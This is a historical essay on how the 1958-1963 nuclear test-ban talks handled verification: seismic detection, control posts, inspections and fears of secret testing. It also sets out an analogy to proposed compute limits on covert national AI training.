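# Verifying the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963, and the claim that rivals could train AI in secret

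## The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 and what had to be verified

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union held talks on a treaty to end nuclear weapons testing. For most of that time they argued about whether a state could accept limits on its weapons if a rival might secretly break the same limits. Proposals to limit the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems now raise a similar question, because opponents argue that a rival, usually China, could build those systems in secret. In both disputes, the answer depends partly on what instruments can detect and from how far away.

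According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, each country entering such an agreement usually takes it as a working hypothesis that the others would cheat if they felt sure enough of not being caught. Verification means confirming that the parties comply and finding any violations. Every monitoring network becomes unreliable below some explosion size, so judging whether a test ban is verifiable requires a political decision about how much a small undetected test would matter, as well as a technical assessment.

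Before the talks began, the two superpowers already disagreed about whether other countries could detect a secret nuclear test. In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no state could explode a nuclear weapon without other countries recording it, so a ban would need no inspectors. Eisenhower answered that the Soviet Union was so large that the United States could count on detecting only the largest weapons. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history of the negotiations, treats this disagreement over verification as the most persistent obstacle to a treaty.

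### From the Conference of Experts to the Moscow treaty

Public pressure for a ban came from radioactive fallout. In March 1954 an American test at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with almost twice the predicted force and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals of May 1955, and in June 1957 it offered for the first time to accept international monitoring. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large test series, it announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick and proposed that technical experts meet first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, not one for scientists, but agreed to the meeting in May.

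The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegations from four Western and four Eastern countries. It agreed on a worldwide monitoring network of about 170 posts. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, said the findings showed that supervising a ban was technically possible. He offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either.

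Those talks, between the three nuclear powers only, opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. All three had tested heavily in the preceding weeks, and the last Soviet shots came on 3 November. A moratorium of nearly three years followed. It rested on public statements of intent with various caveats, without a treaty or inspectors. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it but would give notice before testing again. France, which had no part in the talks, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The three powers came closest to an agreement that spring, when they had settled on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but the smaller underground tests and put those under a further moratorium. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the chance of resolving the rest at a summit in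 Paris disappeared when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and doing so on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. The series included the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. Nobody had caught the Soviet Union in a secret test, but Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that it had obviously been preparing the series for some time, while the American laboratories had not even had permission to buy cable. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, and atmospheric testing in April 1962.

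The three-power conference closed without result on 29 January 1962. The talks then moved to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, a body of five Western, five Eastern and eight non-aligned states that opened in Geneva on 14 March, though France did not take its seat. On 27 August the Western powers submitted two draft treaties, a comprehensive ban on all nuclear tests and a partial ban on all except those underground. The Soviet Union rejected both, the first because it still required inspections and the second because it left underground testing legal.

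After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides softened their positions, though private talks on the number of inspections failed in January 1963. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a partial ban. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, the US Senate consented in September, and the treaty took effect on 10 October. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts it. This clause was meant to stop a government from covering a surface explosion with a little earth and calling it an underground test.

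### Why tests underground were the hard case

The day after the negotiators finished, Kennedy (1963) said in his broadcast *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the treaty covered "only those tests that we ourselves can police". The line between banned and permitted tests followed the physical limits of detection fairly closely.

An explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, which listening posts can record as very low sound, along with radioactive debris and a sharp radio pulse. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville's account of the 1958 conference, written for American intelligence officers, explains that meteors and volcanoes can produce similar pressure waves, and that beyond about 1,000 kilometres the radio pulse is hard to tell from lightning. Debris is far more distinctive but takes longer to collect. Posts on the ground would collect it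 5 to 20 days after the explosion, with considerable error about where it came from. Aircraft could do better within two to five days if they knew roughly where to fly. The experts thought these methods together would detect a one-kiloton explosion, small by the standards of the time, at any height up to 10 kilometres, and that the pressure wave alone would be enough up to 30 or perhaps 50 kilometres. Underwater explosions were even easier to detect, because the oceans carry sound so well that hydrophones can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away.

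Tests in space fit the pattern less well. The experts of 1958 had no measurements from explosions at great height. They discussed satellites that would register gamma rays and neutrons, but made no recommendation. In August 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, still found that tests in outer space or in inland waters would be hard to detect. Kennedy conceded in 1963 that a test millions of miles from Earth might go unnoticed. He argued that the United States could build a system to watch for such tests if it ever needed one, and that a violator would gain little from them because it could learn the same things legally and more cheaply underground. The argument for space therefore depended as much on the small reward for cheating as on the chance of detecting it.

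A nuclear test in the air can be detected by its debris, pressure wave and radio pulse, but the rock around a deep underground explosion traps the debris and blocks the other two. The only signal left is the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause many times a day. When the experts met in 1958, they had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test, the American shot Rainier, fired in Nevada on 19 September 1957.

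### Yield, magnitude and seismic waves

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt), or thousands of tons of TNT. Rainier had a yield of 1.7 kt, the Hiroshima bomb about 13 kt and the 1954 Bikini test about 15,000 kt. Only a small part of the energy of an underground explosion becomes seismic waves. Most of it vaporises, melts and crushes the surrounding rock. The shock wave weakens as it spreads, until the rock only squeezes and springs back. From there it travels as an elastic wave, like the waves from an earthquake.

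P-waves and surface waves matter most for what follows. P-waves (for "primary") travel through the deep interior of the Earth as pulses of compression, much as sound travels through air, and reach a distant station before any other wave. Surface waves spread along the outside of the Earth. They arrive later and oscillate much more slowly, around once every 20 seconds, while a P-wave typically shakes the ground between once every two seconds and five times a second. A third kind, S-waves, also travels through the interior, at roughly half the speed of P-waves, and moves the rock from side to side.

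Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of these waves, on which one unit is a tenfold change in amplitude. For P-waves seismologists calculate it as

m = log₁₀(A/T) + B,

where A is the largest vertical movement of the ground in the first few seconds of the wave, T is the period of the wave, and B is a correction for the distance and depth of the source. The correction is there so that a station nearby and a station on another continent should arrive at the same figure for the same event. In practice they differ, and analysts average over many stations. Surface waves have a magnitude scale of their own, with a similar formula.

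Seismologists can measure an explosion's magnitude, but weapons designers and treaty negotiators care about its yield. Wave amplitude grows more slowly than yield. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the amplitude from a 150 kt explosion as about 50 times that from 1 kt. The conversion also depends on the rock, and in 1958 nobody knew the formula for either country's test site. Seismologists later found m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀Y for tests in Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀Y for the main Soviet test area in Kazakhstan, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. An event of magnitude 4.75 therefore means a bomb of about 10 kt in Nevada but only 2.5 kt in Kazakhstan. Both figures are for tamped explosions, which engineers pack tightly in rock so that the most energy passes into seismic waves.

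### Four separate tasks

Richards and Zavales divide seismic monitoring into four steps, and a network can do well at one and badly at the next. Much of the confusion in the test-ban debate came from treating all four as a single ability called "detection."

Detection means noticing that a seismic event happened. Seismometers can register movements about as small as the spacing of atoms, so they are seldom what limits detection. Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground, and the signal has to stand out above this noise at several stations. Someone then has to work out which wiggles on different records came from the same event. Around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves about as large as Rainier's. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had picked up Rainier no further than 400 kilometres away, then revised the figure to 3,700 kilometres based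 on one record from Alaska. That record also showed numerous other bumps of similar size within 24 hours.

Analysts locate a seismic event from the arrival times of its waves. The gap between the P-wave and the slower S-wave gives a station's distance from the source, much as the gap between lightning and thunder gives the distance to a storm. Distances from three stations fix a point on the map. A full solution gives the latitude, longitude, depth and time of the event, which analysts normally calculate from the arrival of the P-wave at four or more stations. The result always has some error. The experts of 1958 hoped to locate an event equivalent to 5 kt within about five miles, which would still leave about 200 square kilometres to search.

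The talks stuck on identification, which means establishing whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. Depth and location settle most cases, since nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. For the rest, seismologists rely on the pattern of waves. An explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the two should produce different patterns. When the signal is weak, however, noise can hide the difference. An event is unidentified if stations have detected it but the data cannot show that it was an earthquake. Identification requires a clearer signal than detection does, so there are always some small events that a network can detect but not identify.

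The last step is to estimate the explosion's yield. A comprehensive ban does not strictly need this, because any nuclear explosion would break the treaty. But it is essential for a treaty that permits tests below a threshold, such as the 1960 draft, which set the threshold at magnitude 4.75.

### Control posts, on-site inspections and national technical means

The negotiators could choose among three ways of gathering evidence, which differed mainly in how much access they required to the other side's territory.

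A control post was a monitoring station placed on a party's territory under the treaty. In the 1958 plan, each land post would need about 30 specialists plus supporting staff, and would carry equipment for all the agreed methods except hydrophones, which only posts on islands, coasts and ships could use. Posts inside the Soviet Union would record stronger signals from any Soviet test because they would be closer to it. They also addressed a problem of trust. The Soviet delegates suggested relying partly on existing earthquake observatories, but the Western delegates objected that a host country could easily falsify the records.

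An on-site inspection was a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place of a suspicious event. Alexander Akalovsky, who served on the American side, told ADST, an American oral-history archive of diplomacy, that if "a wiggle on the seismograph" looked suspicious, you could send a team to the spot. The team would search for recently used mine shafts or tunnels, excavations, and traces of the supplies and instruments that a test requires. If suspicion was very strong and the location was known precisely, it might drill hundreds of feet down for a sample of radioactive rock. Scoville thought that even this would often be difficult, but that nothing else could prove a deep underground test, since without a visit the accused government could always call it an earthquake.

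National technical means are the monitoring a state carries out by itself, without entering the other's territory. For underground tests this meant seismic stations abroad. P-waves from a shallow source fade roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where a layer of slower rock in the upper mantle bends them away, and grow strong again further out. A station in another country can therefore record a test better than one much nearer. From late 1961 the Soviet Union maintained that such means were enough for every kind of test. The United States and Britain agreed for tests in the air and the sea and, with Kennedy's reservation, in space, so the 1963 treaty needed no control posts, inspectors or international body.

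### The counterpart in AI

In the dispute over AI, what one side might hide is a training run. Developers train a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as it processes huge amounts of text and other data. The total number of calculations this takes is called the training compute. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip now commonly used as a unit of computing capacity (the "H100-equivalent"), can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so a single chip would need nearly 3,000 years. With 16,000 chips the run takes a little over two months, but the chips must exchange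 results constantly, so developers usually put them together in data centres, large buildings with fast internal networks, heavy cooling and their own power supply. At around 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, this run would draw some 22 megawatts continuously. Frontier runs, which produce the most capable models of their time, are now much larger.

These physical needs are one reason why proposed limits on AI often cap training compute. Governments worry about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts, and outsiders might be able to estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. More compute has also generally meant a more capable model. Compute therefore gives negotiators a number to write into an AI agreement, as yield or magnitude did for a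 test ban. But better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed cap becomes less effective over time. A covert project, in this setting, is AI development on chips or in data centres that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement.

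## The American, British and Soviet positions on cheating

The main American case against a test ban was an adversary argument, which holds that restraint is unsafe because a rival would cheat or race ahead. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) traces this thinking to the Second World War, when the United States decided to build an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. The first Soviet test, in 1949, came several years earlier than Americans had expected and made them more afraid of being overtaken. Jacobson and Stein note that anyone who reasoned this way could recommend a new weapon on the grounds that the United States had to stay ahead, without deciding whether the weapon was worth having.

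American supporters of a ban also regarded the Soviet Union as a dangerous rival. They thought it had little to gain from tests small enough to hide, and a lot to lose from being caught.

### Teller and the opponents of a ban

Edward Teller, a physicist who had led the push for the hydrogen bomb, published the best-known version of the adversary argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1958. The Conference of Experts did not meet until six months later, so he was not criticising any particular monitoring network. That July, a West German periodical published a translation of the article beside *Ein Blick nach innen* (Oppenheimer, 1958), an essay by the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory.

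Teller thought that Soviet secrecy and the pace of invention would defeat any system for inspecting disarmament. States could hide nuclear explosives and long-range missiles fairly easily, and new kinds of weapon kept appearing, so an inspector might not know what to look for. He saw the same problem with a test ban. TIME's *Beware the Atomic Bootlegger* quoted him on the supporters' claim that a ban would be "self-policing", because instruments around the world would detect any explosion. Teller replied that this was true only if a state tested openly. He compared a state that tested in secret to a bootlegger, a smuggler of illegal alcohol. Richards and Zavales quote him as writing that in a contest with the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage".

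Secrecy would take money and effort, but in Teller's view the Soviet Union had never been stingy when it saw a military advantage. He believed that the traditions and social structure of the United States guaranteed it would keep its promises. He therefore thought the same treaty would bind an open society more tightly than a closed one.

He also thought stopping tests would do military harm. American designers were working on "clean" weapons with less fallout and on nuclear warheads for shooting down aircraft, and he believed such weapons would allow a limited war with fewer civilian deaths. He concluded that nobody could enforce a ban, that it would make a future war more brutal, and that it would help only a party able and willing to test in secret.

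The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons laboratories, and the Department of Defense had similar misgivings. Just after the Geneva talks opened, *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958) reported that officials in both wanted to keep developing cleaner and smaller weapons. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC until mid-1958, thought the United States needed tests to stay ahead. His successor, John McCone, objected to an unpoliced moratorium. In Congress, conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad system of verification, and by 1963 a House Republican committee under Craig Hosmer of California was doing the same.

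The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further, arguing in April 1963 that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments" (quoted in Burr and Montford's 2003 essay for the National Security Archive). If they were right, a ban would hurt the United States even if the Soviet Union obeyed it. Better seismometers could weaken Teller's point about bootleggers but not this argument. Many opponents held both views, so it is hard to say how much of their opposition depended on concern about cheating.

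The dispute among the scientists was also personal. On 10 December 1958 Teller, who by then directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, visited Strauss, who recorded their conversation (Strauss (1958), *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*). Teller told him that the American scientists at Geneva had overstated what instruments could detect, and that new data from the Hardtack tests showed a 20 kt explosion could go undetected. He also said that the physicists Isidor Rabi, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, whom he regarded as the main forces behind the test ban, had opposed the hydrogen bomb too, and that their advice had always been wrong. He was ready to resign from the laboratory so that he could speak publicly. Neither Eisenhower nor most members of Congress could check the seismology, so to some extent they had to choose which physicists to believe.

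### The Bethe Panel and deterrence by risk of discovery

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee under James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It gave him scientific advice independent of the AEC and the Pentagon. In January 1958 the National Security Council asked for a study of whether anyone could monitor a halt in testing and what each side would lose from it. Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, chaired the study group, which became known as the Bethe Panel.

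Lay (1958), *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, lists military officers, the head of the AEC's military division, and weapons scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore among the panel's members, so the panel was not made up of test-ban enthusiasts. All eleven members agreed to the report.

According to Richards and Zavales, the panel proposed a system of 24 stations in the Soviet Union, along with mobile inspection teams, that could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. But in the declassified report, the panel asked for far more access, including about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate entry for inspection teams to any suspicious place, and the right to fly over parts of both countries. The Air Force, which ran the existing American detection system, estimated in an annex that 43 of the stations would need seismometers. It estimated that the network would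 cost about $100 million to build and $30 million a year to run, and did not expect it to be working before 1961.

The Air Force expected this network to detect almost every underground explosion of 1 kt or more, but not to identify it as nuclear. Each year about 300 disturbances of that size would remain unidentified, and inspectors would have to look into most of them. With a threshold of 5 kt, the number fell to 35. The stations that the United States already operated outside the Soviet Union left about 70 events a year unidentified even at 10 kt and above.

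These numbers look bad for a treaty if the monitors have to catch every test. The National Security Council panel thought they might not have to. It might be enough if Soviet leaders felt that they could not afford the risk of being caught, and this risk would rise quickly if they needed several tests. Suppose that each secret test has an independent chance p of exposure. The chance of at least one exposure in n tests is then

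P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of detecting each test, p, is only 30 percent, a government that needs five tests has an 83 percent chance of being caught. The expected benefit of cheating is positive only when (1 − P)G is greater than PL, where P is the chance of being caught, G is the gain from a series that stays secret, and L is the loss from exposure. In this example, the gain would have to be about five times the loss.

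The figures are invented, and real chances would not be independent, because a hiding place that works once may well work again. But the Air Force pointed out that repeated blasts in one place produce almost identical records at a distant station, so a government that reused a good site would give analysts a clue.

Teller's comparison leaves out both this cumulative risk and the penalty for being caught. A bootlegger can lose some shipments and stay in business, but a government caught in a single secret test could lose the whole treaty, since its rival would then be free to test as well. That penalty depends on how the rival responds. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961 that a violator must fear the response as well as the discovery, and that democratic governments might find reasons not to respond. An ambiguous seismic record would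 give them a good reason to hold back.

Herbert Scoville, the CIA's member of the panel, was more confident in deterrence than his colleagues. He believed far fewer stations, combined with inspection teams on the ground, would deter any significant programme of secret tests, even though they could not guarantee proof of a single very small test. Christian Herter, who became Secretary of State in 1959, was also willing to accept an "imperfect" system, according to the National Security Archive essay. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, thought the United States would be in more danger without a treaty than with one.

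Their critics wanted something closer to certainty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace*, written after the Conference of Experts, called for "complete mutual guarantees" and warned that a treaty one side did not carry out would endanger American safety and debase the idea of treaties. The two camps could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of 300 unidentified events. Better measurements would narrow the disagreement only if both camps accepted some level of risk.

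#### What secret tests could gain

The tolerable risk of cheating depended on what a state could learn from explosions small enough to hide. By 1958 the most powerful weapons had two stages, a fairly small fission bomb (the primary) and a fusion stage that it set off. Designers could improve the primary with small explosions. But the National Security Council panel thought they would probably have to test at about a quarter of full yield to develop a light thermonuclear warhead. For a 500 kt warhead, that would mean a 125 kt explosion, which nobody expected to hide by ordinary means.

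The panel reached a more qualified conclusion about boosted weapons, in which a little fusion fuel increases the yield of a fission bomb. With a sensitive network in place, the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to develop more powerful ones. With a less sensitive network, it could make some progress, but its designers might exceed the safe limit because they could not predict an experiment's yield exactly.

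Teller's side had a valid argument about the smallest weapons. The panel concluded that, except at low yields, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its arsenal through secret tests without a great risk of detection. It also expected small battlefield weapons to matter more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, because they could offset the larger Soviet armies.

#### Whether a ban would protect the American lead

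Supporters also argued that unlimited testing would help the side that was behind. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class at the end of 1958. But physics limits the yield a warhead of a given weight can have, and the United States was already close to that limit for heavy warheads. If testing went on indefinitely, both countries would approach the same limits, and the Soviet Union would improve faster because it had further to go.

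Several of the panel's other findings, however, suggested that a test halt would put the United States at a disadvantage. It found that the Soviet Union would soon have warheads for most of its major military needs, while the United States still wanted lighter ones for its Polaris submarine missiles and for missile defence. The American laboratories might decline if their staff believed the halt was permanent. The Soviet Union would also gain something from leaks and espionage, a version of Teller's point about open societies. The members could not agree on whether a halt would leave the United States militarily better or worse off.

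Richards and Zavales write that the panel judged the risks of a ban small and its political advantages large. This overstates the panel's conclusions, because its terms of reference excluded the policy question. The description better fits Killian's committee, which advised Eisenhower later in April 1958 that stopping after that summer's tests would preserve an American technical advantage for a few years.

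#### The complaint that the panel ignored evasion

The documents show that the Bethe Panel considered deliberate evasion, although Teller said it had completely ignored the subject, and Richards and Zavales repeat his criticism without challenging it. Bethe and Harold Brown, a physicist from Livermore, wrote an appendix on how a state might conceal underground tests. The panel warned that an explosion in compressible material might produce a much weaker signal than Rainier had. The annexes in Lay include a section on concealed Soviet tests and raise the possibility that the Soviet Union would send submarines to test in remote southern waters, where the United States had few stations.

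The panel lacked the theory of decoupling, the use of a large cavity to muffle an explosion. Physicists worked it out in 1959, and Bethe himself presented it to the Soviet delegates at Geneva that November. In an article for *The Atlantic* in August 1960, he wrote that he had felt deeply embarrassed, because the theory implied that the United States thought the Soviets capable of cheating on a massive scale. Teller would not have been embarrassed, because he thought any sensible policy had to start from that assumption.

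A big deception would also need miners, trucks and instruments, so the panel did not rely on seismology alone. It called ordinary intelligence work "an important and possibly essential back-up" to seismology. This only partly helps the supporters' case, because Soviet secrecy also made intelligence work difficult.

### The British position

The British government mostly sided with the American supporters of a ban, and was more willing than Washington to accept less certainty to get an agreement. According to Richards and Zavales, British delegates had suggested in 1957 that technical groups study monitoring, and the Soviet Union accepted the suggestion. At the Conference of Experts in 1958, two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations worldwide, which the Soviet delegation found unacceptable. Sir William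 Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a network of about 170 posts, which the conference adopted in modified form. He aimed to identify 90 percent of events at 5 kt, and accepted that the network would identify only a small share at 1 kt.

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, applied the same logic to inspections. In Moscow in early 1959, he suggested to Khrushchev that each side allow a fixed number of visits a year. Inspectors would not have to visit every suspicious site, because a government that did not know which sites they would choose could not count on hiding a test. Britain also had less to lose from a halt in testing, because it could obtain American weapon designs under an agreement signed in July 1958.

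### The Soviet objection to inspectors

Soviet leaders feared instead that the West would use the treaty's verification to spy on them. A foreigner with a legal right to travel through Soviet territory could help American bomber planners choose targets, whether or not he was looking for explosions. The Soviet Union could therefore object to inspectors without intending to cheat, and it could claim that national technical means already made them unnecessary.

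The Soviet Union did not consistently insist on relying on national means alone. Bulganin had taken that position in 1956, but a year later the Soviet Union offered to accept control posts on its territory. Richards and Zavales explain that at first it objected mainly to inspections before any treaty commitment, which it said would serve American espionage and give the Soviet Union nothing in return. In the talks that followed, it wanted host countries to supply most of the staff of the control posts, and it wanted a veto over inspections. It later dropped the veto. It did not return to relying on national means alone until late 1961, and at the end of 1962 Khrushchev again offered a few inspections.

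The Soviet Union was wrong on the technical claim, at least by the measurements of 1958. Stations outside its borders could detect fairly large underground explosions but could not reliably identify them. Soviet delegates may have believed that the science would improve, or they may have cared less about the difference between detection and identification. They had less reason than the Americans to worry about secret tests, because the United States was an open society and they could learn a good deal about it from its newspapers.

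The Soviet charge that inspection would be used for spying was much better founded. In the 1958 annexes in Lay, the CIA wrote that stations and inspection teams inside the Soviet Union would "greatly increase our overt and covert intelligence collection capabilities" against many other targets, including the disposition of Soviet forces, early warning and the economy. It called this a "bonus". The agency also expected to recruit informants to help catch violations. Eisenhower spoke more politely, but according to the National Security Archive essay, he too valued inspection partly as a way of opening Soviet society to "qualified observers". Until May 1960, American U-2 planes were also photographing Soviet territory without permission.

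Khrushchev said after one failed round of talks that the Western scientists who favoured inspection were trying to introduce spies into the Soviet Union. He was more candid in his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Soviet strategy depended partly on bluff. Khrushchev boasted of missiles coming off the production line like sausages, but in September 1961 American intelligence, with the help of satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By then the United States had learned much of what Soviet secrecy had protected, which weakens the Soviet objection to inspection for the later years of the talks, although the locations of individual sites were still worth hiding.

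The United States also had secrets to protect from a monitoring system. The Air Force advised against revealing the locations of its detection stations, partly because this would compromise the small countries that hosted them. American law also classified the results of debris analysis, since radioactive particles from a bomb can reveal how it was built. The American and Soviet governments each wanted to detect the other's tests without revealing their other secrets.

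When the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, the West could not easily tell whether it was hiding tests or hiding its weakness. Opponents of a ban took the refusal as a sign that the Soviets intended to cheat, but the intelligence benefits of inspection, as the CIA itself described them, were reason enough for the Soviets to resist. Their resistance was therefore weak evidence of whether they would have complied with a ban.

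### The 1961 resumption as evidence

Both American camps could cite the Soviet Union's return to testing in September 1961 as support for their views. The Soviets had prepared the new series during the moratorium, while the United States had made no comparable preparations. Teller had predicted this kind of asymmetry between a closed society and an open one, and in this case he was right.

But the Soviet Union tested openly, and almost entirely in the atmosphere. In a 1957 estimate, which the National Security Council panel cited, American intelligence had predicted that Soviet leaders would probably denounce a moratorium openly and blame the West if they badly needed to test and the risk of detection was reasonably high. The CIA repeated the prediction in the 1958 annexes.

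The prediction did not fully vindicate deterrence, because it assumed a monitoring system with stations inside the Soviet Union, and the moratorium had none. If the Soviet Union had wanted to test small weapons underground, it could have escaped notice more easily between 1958 and 1961 than under any treaty then under discussion. American agencies could not rule out that it had done so. A week after testing resumed, they noted in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) that if there had been secret tests, the Soviet Union would use some of the new tests to exploit the results.

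Later evidence makes it unlikely that the Soviet Union tested secretly during the moratorium. The list of Soviet nuclear tests that the Russian government published in 1996 contains none between November 1958 and September 1961, and it dates the first underground test to 11 October 1961, after the moratorium had ended. The list is the government's own account, but by then Russia had little reason to conceal a test from 35 years earlier.

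The choice of open tests also reflects what the Soviet Union wanted to learn. The intelligence estimate says that a major reason for the resumption was the military and technical requirements that Soviet commanders were pressing on Khrushchev, and that Soviet interest in the negotiations had visibly faded since early spring. Bethe led the scientists who assessed the results in early 1962. In a broadcast on 2 March, Kennedy reported substantial Soviet gains, especially in warheads with a large yield for their weight, and warned that another Soviet series could be dangerous if the United States did not test in reply. As the Bethe Panel had argued four years earlier, a state could hardly make such gains with explosions small enough to hide. Khrushchev also wanted to intimidate the West during the Berlin crisis, which secret tests could not do.

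The episode is therefore good evidence of the danger usually called breakout, in which a state prepares in secret, leaves an agreement suddenly, and gains ground before its rivals can catch up. It is poor evidence that the Soviet Union would have cheated underground. Kennedy said in the same broadcast that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. But the kind of inspectors discussed at Geneva would have been little help, because they would have been looking for explosions, and there were none to find until the Soviet Union had announced that it was leaving. Being ready to test again at short notice was better protection. When the Joint Chiefs accepted the partial ban in 1963, their conditions included such readiness, continued underground testing, and better national means of detection.

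## Telling underground explosions from earthquakes

When the Conference of Experts met in July 1958, only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology. They recorded on paper, seldom shared the records, and knew earthquakes and small chemical explosions far better than nuclear ones. Rainier, at 1.7 kt, had been the only contained underground nuclear test. The American delegates thought its readings too inconsistent to predict the signals from other explosions. The Soviet delegates were more hopeful, and argued that theory and the records of TNT explosions would make up for the lack of nuclear data. The experts still had to state how well a network would perform, and for underground explosions they calculated this from Rainier.

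### The first-motion test

The conference accepted only one method of telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward on every side, so its P-wave begins with a compression and the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, each sliding block squeezes the rock ahead of it and stretches the rock behind it, so the P-wave begins with a compression in some directions and a stretching, or rarefaction, in others. A rarefaction first moves the ground down, so an analyst who finds a clear downward first movement at even one station can rule out an explosion.

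Upward movement at every station does not prove an explosion, because the stations may all lie in directions where an earthquake pushed outward. The experts therefore wanted clear readings from several sides. According to Scoville, they agreed that for the network to identify 90 percent of earthquakes, at least five well-placed stations had to record the direction of first motion. Most unidentified events would be ordinary earthquakes, and very few, if any, would be bombs.

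An analyst using this method could also mistake an explosion for an earthquake, which would help a cheater. The first swing of a P-wave is often small, and if background noise hides it, the analyst may take the next swing, which goes the other way, for the first. To guard against this, the experts of 1958 required the first swing to be at least twice as large as the noise, though some of the scientists already thought that too lenient.

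### Three designs for a network

Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 control posts. He had spaced them to detect explosions in the air and relied on existing earthquake observatories to help detect underground ones. Jacobson and Stein report that the Western delegates expected his posts alone to identify 5 percent of 1 kt underground explosions, 50 percent of 5 kt ones and 90 percent of 20 kt ones. The delegates also objected that anyone could make a compression look like a rarefaction at most observatories by switching a few wires. Fedorov wanted to use features of the seismic record besides first motion. The Western scientists refused because they thought nobody had yet proved another method.

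Harold Brown and Richard Latter, a physicist at RAND, worked out the American design of about 650 posts. They started from the result they wanted for a 1 kt explosion and required that five stations record the first motion. The design needed so many posts because a weak signal stays clear of the noise only over a short distance. If the useful range halves, a network needs about four times as many posts to cover the same area.

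William Penney's compromise kept the American method but raised the target to 5 kt. It called for about ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, of which 100 to 110 would stand on continents and the rest on islands. Each land post would have a cluster of about ten seismometers. The posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and up to 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter parts of the continents. The Soviet delegates calculated that 130 posts would be enough for 5 kt, but accepted the Western number shortly before the conference ended. The experts expected that, with this network, between 20 (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American estimate) earthquakes a year would still be indistinguishable from explosions of 5 kt or more.

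Nobody had based the 5 kt threshold on a judgement about which Soviet tests would be dangerous. When Penney's design was introduced, the head of the Western delegation, James Fisk, suggested a report describing all three designs and what each could do. Fedorov would agree only to a report that recommended one. Over the following days Fisk tried hard to find out from Washington whether the risk left by Penney's network was acceptable, but could not get an answer. The experts recommended the network anyway, so the governments began treaty talks with one network and one promised threshold, both calculated from a single small explosion.

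### What the Hardtack shots changed

The United States fired several more underground shots in Nevada in the autumn of 1958, as part of the Hardtack II series. Two of them, Logan and Blanca, produced records good enough to test the experts' estimates. Logan had a yield of 5 kt. Blanca, which the Americans then estimated at 19 kt, went off on 30 October, the day before the treaty talks opened.

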